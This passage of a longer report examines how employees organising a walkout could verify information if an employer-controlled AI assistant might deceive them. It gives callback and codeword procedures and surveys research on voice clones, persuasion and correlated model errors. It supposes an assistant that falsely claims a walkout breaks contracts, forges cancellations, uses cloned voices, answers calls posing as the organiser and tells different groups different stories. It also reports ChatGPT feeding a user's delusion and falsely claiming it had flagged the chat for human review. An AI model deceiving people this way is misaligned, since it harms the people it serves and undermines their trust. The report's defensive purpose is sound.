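The effect is limited to the people in the room. A colleague who hears about the vote afterwards learns the result, but the people who voted did not see that colleague learn it. *Common Knowledge on Networks* describes an easier alternative, in which an organiser tells people one by one and learns whether each is willing. That may be enough for three friends. With forty people, the organiser would know who was coming, but each colleague would have to rely on the organiser's word.

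### When everyone has had the same briefing

Colleagues talking in a canteen don't need an AI intermediary, but they may bring ideas they got from one. Suppose an AI assistant has falsely told each of forty colleagues that a walkout would break their contracts. When they compare notes, their agreement looks like forty separate confirmations, even though they all got the claim from the same assistant.

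An experiment on political news suggests that talking would not correct the error. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) studied framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out. Participants read one of two versions of an article about a proposed campaign finance reform, one stressing free speech and the other the influence of special interests. Some then discussed the issue in small groups, either with people who had read the same version or in a mixed group. Without discussion, the version people read affected how much they supported the reform. Discussion in a mixed group removed that effect, but discussion among people who had read the same version did not.

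The result suggests that talking in person limits a controller's ability to tell people different things. If the assistant tells half the staff Thursday and the other half Friday, they may discover the discrepancy over a single lunch. But a false claim about the contract can go undetected through many lunches if everyone has heard the same claim. A controller that knows who eats with whom could even tell each table a different story, as long as the tables rarely talk to one another.

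The most useful person at the table may therefore be someone who doesn't use the assistant. If 20% of staff don't use it and people sit down at random, a table of six has a 74% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% don't use it, the chance is 26%. But people don't choose their company at random. Mutz (2025), in *The Persistence of Cross-Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere*, recalls finding that as of 1996 most Americans talked little about politics with people who disagreed with them. Colleagues don't choose one another, so an office may mix people better than a circle of friends does.

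Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person who disagreed with them. People whose chatbot agreed with everything they said later expressed agreement with the person in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after a balanced chatbot and 31% after one that always disagreed. Before the second conversation began, 59% of those who used the disagreeing chatbot had changed their stated position, compared with 31% of those who used the balanced one. A chatbot can therefore affect how people treat each other's arguments as well as what they believe, although this experiment used an old model (GPT-3.5) and a research assistant following a script.

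Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ran a much larger test with 1,173 people in groups of three. Before discussing a US policy, some people spent seven minutes with an AI that asked neutral questions about their reasoning. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. The AI led people to change their minds earlier. Of those who used it, 30% adjusted their rating of the policy before the discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end, people in all three conditions had moved about the same distance from their starting views.

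During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in groups prepared by the AI session, 0.45 in those prepared by written reflection and 0.37 in those prepared by the video. The groups prepared by AI also had better discussions, mainly where members had started on opposite sides. Li and colleagues note that preparing every member of a group in the same way is unrealistic in public life. But it would be normal in an office where everyone uses the same assistant.

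Both experiments used typed discussion, and Li and colleagues' AI was designed not to steer anyone, so neither tested whether people talking in person could undo a deliberately slanted briefing. Druckman and Nelson's result is still the best guide, and it suggests that this depends on whether anyone in the group heard something different.

### Whether colleagues can out-persuade an assistant

If the assistant argues against the walkout, the organiser has to win people back. Barnes argued that existing persuasion campaigns are limited mainly by how little personalised time they get with each person. Barnes suggested that friends and partners probably sway people's views much more, though good data are hard to find. This favours colleagues who eat lunch together every day. But by the same argument, AI systems could become very influential if people spent enough time with them.

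An experiment with 3,160 people suggests that spending a long time with a chatbot is not enough by itself to change people's views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid people to use it regularly. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began arguing against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

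The hidden persuasion was weak largely because the topic seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. An office assistant would probably have more chances to persuade staff during a walkout, because they would ask it about their contracts, their pay and who else was going.

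AI is very persuasive once a conversation turns to the subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about UK policy, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. Ordinary people moved their partner's agreement by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. Extra coaching for the debaters did not close the gap. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver.

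In a single conversation of equal length, an ordinary colleague would probably be less persuasive than the assistant. But the persuaders in these experiments were strangers who typed, while a colleague can talk to the same person every day for weeks, and so can several others. The experiments do not show how much such familiarity would help.

### Reach and speed

Talk can reach thousands of people within a week. Suppose one person starts a message and everyone who has heard it tells three new people a day. The number of people who know it then quadruples daily, reaching 4,096 after six days and passing 10,000 on the seventh.

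In practice, people soon start telling others who already know. The right-hand column of the table shows how the message spreads through a community of 10,000 if everyone who knows it tells three people picked at random each day.

| Day | People who know if every contact is new | People who know if contacts are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 960 |
| 6 | 4,096 | about 3,200 |
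| 7 | all 10,000 | about 7,400 |
| 8 | all 10,000 | about 9,700 |
| 10 | all 10,000 | almost all |

Overlap makes little difference until about a tenth of the community knows. Real contacts overlap much sooner, because friends tend to share friends. A team of eight who mostly talk to one another would run out of new people to tell by the second day, and the message would spread no further until someone spoke to another team. People may also lose interest. If each person tells three others the day after hearing the message and then stops, the message takes nine days to reach more than 10,000 people, even with no overlap.

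Retelling introduces errors too. Suppose each retelling has a 5% chance of dropping the condition "unless the talks succeed", and nobody puts it back. Using the seven-day figures with no overlap, about 23% of the people reached would hear the message without the condition.

If contacts did not overlap, an organiser who started talking to people on Monday morning could reach all forty colleagues by Wednesday evening, in time for a walkout at noon on Thursday. A late change is a bigger problem. If the assistant sends out a forged cancellation on Thursday morning, it reaches all forty at once, and the organiser has only a few hours to find them and deny it.

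Word of mouth also informs people privately, so it does not create common knowledge. A large organisation can create it among some of its members by using delegates. Ten thousand people could meet in 250 groups of forty, and each group could send one delegate to a hall. The 250 delegates would all hear how every group had voted, while everyone else would depend on what their own delegate told them.

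Distance is harder to overcome. If a third of the staff work from home or in another city, a canteen meeting leaves them out, and travelling to meet them takes time and money that the assistant doesn't need to spend. Staff may need to meet only once, since people who exchange cryptographic keys in person can later verify messages sent over channels they don't trust.

### Phones, wearables and invitations

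A phone on the table or a wearable with a microphone can let a controller hear a conversation it cannot change. Everyone present still knows who spoke and who agreed, so the plan remains reliable, but it is no longer secret. The controller can then use other channels to act on what it heard, for example by sending reassuring messages about pay to the colleagues who sounded least sure.

Leaving phones outside the room reduces this risk, although forty phones that stop moving at the same time may reveal a meeting. The cameras and key cards that Steffens described don't depend on phones. Earphones that translate speech as people talk create a different risk because they put an AI intermediary between two people at the same table. Whoever controls it could alter what each of them hears.

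Many face-to-face meetings are also arranged by message. If staff use the assistant to agree on a time and book a room, its controller can tell half of them that the meeting has moved. Habits such as eating lunch at noon let people meet without an invitation, but those habits are weakening as people spend less time with others (see the section on convenience and network effects). The section on whether people switch channels covers protests during internet shutdowns, when people had to organise without much of their usual messaging.

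## Phone calls as a check

A colleague who works from home cannot ask about the walkout over lunch, but can phone the organiser. If an email arrives on Wednesday night moving the walkout to Friday, a two-minute call is the natural way to check whether it is genuine. The call travels over a different network from the email, so whoever altered the email may have no power over the call. The colleague also knows the organiser's voice, and can ask questions and hear the answers at once.

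Institutions have long relied on the same check. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the examples of a bank that authorises transfers by voice call and an employee who follows instructions after recognising the boss's voice. By late 2026, people can no longer assume that any of the three properties holds.

### Whether listeners can recognise a cloned voice

Voice cloning software learns a person's voice from a short recording and can then say any sentence in that voice. To fool the colleague, a clone has to sound both like the organiser and like a human being. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that listeners judge these two separately, and experiments have measured both.

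Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips, without being told that some were artificial, and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener judged a clone and the real voice it copied to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices. In a second experiment, 300 other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

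Clones did less well in a larger experiment with the voices of 100 public figures. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) found that 1,290 listeners took a clone for the person it copied in 59% of their responses. But the listeners judged two real recordings of one person to be the same speaker only 69% of the time, so the clones did almost as well as the real voices. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice can vary a good deal between occasions. Listeners mistook real recordings of two different people for the same speaker 26% of the time.

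The largest test of whether people can spot artificial speech is an online game in which 1,768 players judged clips from 138 voice systems. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report that players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61.3% of fakes from commercial services. Players' judgments of real voices changed more. They accepted 64.1% as real, down from 72.7% in 2021. Part of that fall may be due to the clips, because the newer game took some of its real speech from collections published after 2021.

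At these rates, the colleague learns fairly little by listening. Suppose the colleague thinks there is an even chance that the voice on the phone is fake. If it sounds real, the chance that it is fake falls only to 31%, or to 38% for a clone made with a commercial service. If it sounds fake, there is still a 34% chance that it is the organiser. Either mistake could help a controller, because a colleague who believes the clone will stay at work on Thursday, and one who hangs up on the real organiser may do the same.

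Most of the listeners in these experiments didn't know the speakers, whereas the colleague may have worked with the organiser for years. The evidence on familiar voices is mixed. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025), 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones as less trustworthy than the recordings or about the same, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends therefore seem to notice something that strangers miss. But in one of the twelve earlier studies reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), students recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

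The experiment most like a real call involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. The researchers cloned one person's voice and used it to phone the other from what appeared to be a trusted number. According to *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), the cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive. Fourteen participants are too few to estimate how often such a call would succeed. But the participants in each pair knew each other's voices well, and they still saw no immediate defence except a codeword.

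Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, but stopped improving after about twenty. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

Software does much better on recordings. The detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, although they note that detectors often fail on voice systems that are new to them. *SENTRY* (2026) proposes a detector for live calls and notes that existing tools analyse recordings after the conversation is over. A detector on the colleague's phone would also need access to the call, so the colleague would have to trust whoever controls the detector.

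### When the second channel is fake too

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a secret transaction. According to a CNN report carried by the US television station KTVZ, the employee suspected phishing but put those doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. The employee sent 200 million Hong Kong dollars, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office, about a week after the first contact. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said they had not broken into any of its systems.

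The employee followed the usual advice and looked for confirmation on a second channel. But the fraudsters had invited the employee to the call, so it was no more independent than the email.

The call was not live. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the legislature in June 2024, police believed the fraudsters had made it in advance from videos and voice clips of the officer that they found online. The fraudsters and the employee never interacted during the meeting, so an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. The same answer describes a similar fraud in May 2024, in which a fake chief financial officer appeared in a video meeting for nearly 30 minutes and persuaded an employee of a trading company to send almost 4 million Hong Kong dollars.

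Voice messages also prevent the listener from asking questions. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors posing as senior US officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages, many of them to other officials. After winning a target's trust, they sent a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging platform. In June 2025 someone posed as the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, on the messaging app Signal. The Washington Post, citing a State Department cable, reported that the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. As in the Arup case, the impostors chose the channel on which their targets would hear the reassuring voice.

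Fraudsters continued to imitate particular people in 2026. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) covers one case, and *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning before the US midterm elections. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints about such impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. These totals include calls in which a person lied about who they were without cloning a voice, so they do not show how common cloned voices are.

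These frauds all targeted money, information or access, but a fake call can also discourage people from acting together. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Barrington and colleagues report that the person who made the recording received $150 for it. An employer's assistant could ring all forty colleagues on Thursday morning in the organiser's voice and tell them that the walkout was off.

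Such calls can be live rather than recorded. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes ViKing, a research system that connected a language model and a synthetic voice to the phone network and obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates in controlled experiments. In the paper's own experiment, 22 listeners heard the opening seconds of scam calls, half read by people and half by AI. They correctly identified whether the speaker was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The experiment used two AI voices, neither of them a clone, and the human speakers read from scripts.

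A prompt and sensible reply shows only that the caller is not a simple recording. The colleague could ask about something they did with the person the caller claims to be. That would expose a stranger with a cloned voice, but it might not expose an AI assistant that has handled both people's mail and calendars for years.

### AI that takes part in the call

Even if the right person answers, an AI intermediary may be handling what the two people hear. Apple's and Google's phones now include features that ask unknown callers why they are ringing before the owner picks up, translate a conversation live, and summarise it afterwards. Answering agents go further and hold the conversation themselves. One is Daisy, built by the British phone company O2. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a convincing persona designed to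 waste phone scammers' time.

| Feature | What it does | Could its controller withhold words? | Could its controller alter words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call screening | Asks callers why they are ringing and shows the owner their answer | Yes, or the whole call | Yes, in the answer it shows |
| Answering agent | Talks to callers in the owner's place | Yes | Yes, it can invent the owner's replies |
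| Live translation | Speaks or displays each person's words in the other's language | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | Listens, then writes an account of the call | Only from the written account | Only in the written account |
| Scam warning | Listens for signs of fraud and alerts the owner | No | No |

The greatest risk to someone checking a message by phone is that an AI agent answers the call. Suppose the assistant has forged the email that moves the walkout to Friday, and also answers the organiser's phone when the organiser is busy. The colleague rings to ask whether the email is genuine, and the assistant says it is. The check fails because the same AI controls both the email and the phone call. If the assistant identifies itself as an AI, the colleague can ask to speak to the organiser, but a dishonest assistant could use a clone of the organiser's voice.

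Call screening matters more when the organiser is calling. A colleague may not answer if their phone shows "wants to talk about lunch", even though the organiser said the call was about Thursday. Screening usually applies to unsaved numbers, so organisers who call from personal phones to avoid the employer's system are more likely to be screened.

Live translation on a call carries the same risk as translating earphones at a canteen table. If the phone also plays the original voice, a listener who knows a few words of the language may notice a change. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, can speak the translation in a voice that resembles the speaker's. Deceptive software could use the same ability to replace a word between two people who share a language, but it would have to delay the speech long enough to recognise the word, and the rest of the conversation might no longer make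 sense.

Call summaries and scam warnings analyse the audio without changing it, so the colleague still hears what the organiser says. But both features let a controller listen in, and a false scam warning could persuade the colleague to hang up on the real organiser.

### Whether the call is on a separate network

The company that runs a messaging app's chats usually runs its calls too. Meta runs both in WhatsApp, and Microsoft runs both in Teams. If the company altered or delayed a message, a colleague who calls through the same app to check it gets little independent confirmation. The same applies to a desk phone that runs on the employer's chat software.

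A phone call between customers of different UK networks depends on both companies, because the recipient's network has to connect the call. The *Statement* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, keeps rules in force until March 2031 that require all landline and mobile providers to give one another access for this purpose. Ofcom dropped a further connection duty on BT, the largest landline provider, because it judged that the risk of networks being unable to connect with one another had fallen.

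A call between two networks is therefore separate from the email assistant, but it relies on both phone companies. Either could block the call and could usually listen to it, because ordinary calls are not end-to-end encrypted. If the colleague is more worried about someone hearing the plan, a call in an encrypted messaging app is often better. If the bigger worry is someone falsifying the plan, an ordinary call is better because it avoids whoever controls the messages.

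Phone networks now carry most calls as data packets, using the same methods as the internet. Many home phones plug into a broadband router, so a router fault can cut off both calls and email. But this shared connection does not give the email assistant control of the call. That risk is greater on the handset, where one operating system may store the contacts, display the caller's number, place the call and run the assistant.

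### How to call back

Someone who receives an unexpected message or call can still use the phone as a check, as long as the person who sent it does not choose how the check happens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hang up, or leave the message unanswered, and do nothing it asks. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, advises people to end suspicious calls and verify them through another channel. This stops a caller from using urgency to prevent a check. The FBI reports that some scammers keep victims on the phone throughout the fraud and urge them not to tell anyone. The caller can still win by wasting time if the deadline is close.
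2. Find the person's number in a source that is older than the message and outside the assistant's control, such as a paper staff list or a note made when the two people met. This stops an attacker from supplying a false number in the message itself. An attacker could still have persuaded the phone company to move the real number to a different SIM card.
3. Place the call yourself, preferably as an ordinary call from a phone that the employer does not manage. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) describes faking a caller's number as trivial. But a fake number on the colleague's screen does not let the attacker receive calls made to the real one. An answering agent could still pick up, the organiser's phone could be forwarding its calls, or software on the colleague's phone could be redirecting them.
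4. Ask the person who answers for a phrase that the two of you agreed in person. A clone can say any phrase but does not know which one to say, and neither does an answering agent. A controller that can hear the call will learn the phrase, however, and one that can alter the call can let the organiser say it and then change what follows.

In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports that a voice expert recommends the last step to every family, and the participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* reached the same conclusion. The person who answers must say the phrase first, because a caller who said it first could be giving it to an impostor. The phrase should not appear in any email, note or calendar that the assistant can read. Each pair of people needs its own phrase, because if all forty colleagues shared one, a single informer could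 give it to the employer.

The two people can also protect the answer itself by agreeing on two code words, which work like the number tags that protect a written message. Suppose "heron" means that the plan stands and "lantern" means that it has changed. If the organiser says "Yes, Thursday, heron", a controller trying to turn this into a cancellation has to replace "heron" with "lantern", a word it has never heard. If the pair picked their words at random from a list of a thousand, the controller has roughly a one in a thousand chance of guessing correctly. Like the tags, each word can be used safely only once. "Lantern" would not tell the colleague what the new plan is, so the details would need a separate check.

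A phrase, like a shared key, cannot get a blocked call through or hide who called whom, which phone companies record. It also does not help if the organiser is speaking under pressure or has been misled about the plan.

Calling back also takes time. Suppose a forged cancellation reaches all forty colleagues at ten on Thursday morning, two hours before the walkout. If each of them rings the organiser and talks for three minutes, the last call ends at noon, and until then most of them hear an engaged tone. They could finish much sooner by passing the answer on. The organiser rings one colleague, then both ring someone new, and the number of people who know keeps doubling every three minutes. Six rounds would reach everyone in 18 minutes if every call connects immediately. The colleagues would need to plan the order beforehand and agree code words with the people they would be speaking to. One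 dishonest or mistaken person early in the chain could mislead everyone who hears the news through them.

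## Asking a rival company's AI

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks the conversation convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet, and his best friend was drawn in too. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, reports that Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Each time it reassured him. It also urged him to warn security experts and government agencies. When almost none of them answered, ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious.

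Brooks finally described the discovery to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it admitted that the discovery was false.

Staff planning the walkout could use a rival AI in the same way. If the office assistant tells them that walking out would break their contracts, they can show a contract to another company's AI and ask whether that's true. The second AI can check the claim against the contract and published law. It can't tell them whether the organiser moved the walkout to Friday, because it never saw the original email. It also answers each person separately, so forty colleagues who ask at home may all learn that the walkout is lawful without learning that the others know it too.

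Brooks had access to Gemini because his employer paid for it. Staff who distrust their employer would need an account the employer does not manage.

### A new company and a clean start

Hill and Freedman also tested whether other companies' chatbots would have broken the delusion sooner. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and had each model write the next reply. At every point tested, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

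Hill and Freedman concluded that Gemini had helped Brooks because it received the whole fantastical story in a single message instead of building it up piece by piece. A language model bases its replies partly on the conversation so far, so if an assistant has already praised a formula for days, any company's model is likely to continue the praise.

The test covered one man's conversation and two models from 2025. It also doesn't show whether Brooks needed another company's AI, since a new conversation with ChatGPT might have worked just as well.

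A year later, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test. The researchers took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced such delusions, had newer models write the next reply at each point, and used another AI model to judge the replies. In the original conversations, 86% of the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false belief. That rate is high partly because the researchers had picked out harmful passages. GPT-5.4 showed such behaviour in 16% of its replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64% and a version of Grok 4.20 in 70%. Switching to another company's AI halfway through a conversation can therefore help a lot or very little, depending on the company.

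Moore and colleagues also found that each extra 100 messages of earlier conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points. But some models seem to resist this effect. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes an experiment in which researchers played a deluded user over 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro performed worst, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation went on.

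Ordinary office work can also shift a model's stated beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs moved most after debate and persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet's were more prone to gradual change as it read and did research. An assistant that has worked with an employer's documents for months could therefore lean towards the employer's view without anyone intending it.

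A new chat does not always give a clean start. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, pointed out that ChatGPT's memory feature carries material over from earlier chats. Users can avoid this by switching the feature off or using a service that has no history with them. It also helps to give the second assistant the contract itself rather than the first assistant's summary, and to ask an open question. An employee who writes "my assistant says a walkout would break my contract, is that right?" passes the first assistant's claim to the second.

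Asking the first assistant to check itself is a much weaker test than asking a rival company's AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full Brooks transcript. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no ability to do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claim convincing enough to ask the company whether it was true.

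A clean start also has a drawback, because an AI that doesn't know the background has to judge a claim by how likely it sounds. This worked for Brooks because his claim was absurd. But an employee who writes "my assistant is hiding my colleagues' emails from me" may get a similar answer even if the claim is true. In December 2026, a model that had not seen the news might well have dismissed the idea that an AI had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, which was true by then.

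### When rival models make the same mistake

Even with a clean start, the second AI may make the same mistake as the first. Two rivals could also mislead a user because their training gave them the same aim, or because they were working together. Researchers have measured shared mistakes directly, but the case for the other two dangers is still mostly theoretical.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

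Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models built on the same architecture. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to get a second opinion that is both accurate and independent. A model from another company may also be less independent than it seems. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

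Models show the same pattern on legal questions, which staff might well ask before a walkout. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Many of these mistakes came from an option that looked right.

Different companies' models also seem to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

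Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Part of the correlation between the models' errors arises because both errors on a question include the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had learned anything false.

Spiro then looked for signs that people were picking up the models' biases. The study used 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, the site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they were also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. With so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters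 are much more accurate than the models, so they have less reason to copy a model's answer than an office worker with a question about employment law does.

A further comparison suggested that the models may have learned the bias from people. The topics on which human forecasters erred before ChatGPT's release closely matched those on which the models erred, but the match disappeared after the release. The comparison covered only five topics, so the match could be due to chance. If the models did learn the bias from what people wrote, a rival AI would be a poor check on a mistake that people were already making.

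### How much of the agreement is just difficulty

Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and both models always get them right. On the hard half, each is wrong 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong on 30% of all questions, and both are wrong on 18%. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 9%. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.43, even though their errors on any particular question are independent.

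One of the researchers behind the multiple-choice results helped re-examine them in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). The paper estimates the difficulty of every question and answer option, then checks whether the models still agreed more than those estimates would predict. Most of the excess agreement shrank or disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

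But the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own answers. If every model learned the same false fact, a question about it would look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the method found almost no excess agreement. The agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the models on the leaderboard were independent or so alike that the method could not detect the similarity. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

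Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, partly addressed this problem by measuring difficulty from people's answers. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair of sentences, and Kohli treated a pair as harder if those people disagreed more. If the models had erred independently at each level of difficulty, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or about 14% with a finer scale. This makes difficulty alone an unlikely explanation but does not rule it out, because some sentences may be hard for models without being hard for people.

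When two AIs give an employee wrong answers about a contract, the best next step depends on why they were wrong. If both models learned the same false fact, an AI with different training might correct it. If the question is simply hard, the employee would do better to ask an employment lawyer.

### What a second or third opinion is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, then

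effective number of opinions = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With Kohli's nine models and an average correlation of 0.39, this is 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2. The table gives the result for other numbers of models and other correlations.

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
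| 30 | 30 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Asking more models can never provide the equivalent of more than 1/r independent opinions, where r is the correlation between the models. At a correlation of 0.39, that limit is about 2.6. The second opinion adds more than any later one. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The chance that a second AI repeats a mistake depends on accuracy as well as correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied cases where two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims, the share they both accept is

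p² + r·p(1 − p)

Suppose each assistant wrongly accepts one false claim in ten, and the correlation between their errors is 0.39. Both then accept 4.5% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. So if the first assistant wrongly accepts that a walkout would break the contract, there is a 45% chance that the second does too. Asking the second assistant would catch a little over half of the first one's mistakes, compared with nine in ten if their errors were independent.

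Choosing a model from a different family reduces the correlation, but the benefit can be small. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' answers, that share rose slightly. If the model from a different family is less accurate, its extra errors can easily cancel out the benefit of its independence.

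Choosing models more carefully works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, usually by less than two per hundred questions, though on a set of difficult science questions the number fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per hundred. Ordinary users have no easy way to choose models this way.

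Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting among those models could not have produced a right answer to these problems. Adding more models of the same kind cannot reduce the risk that all of them fail below a certain minimum, just as adding messaging channels cannot when they share a cause of failure.

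Taking a vote can also hide a right answer. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model. If one AI disagrees with two others about the contract, the disagreement is a reason to read the contract rather than accept the majority's answer.

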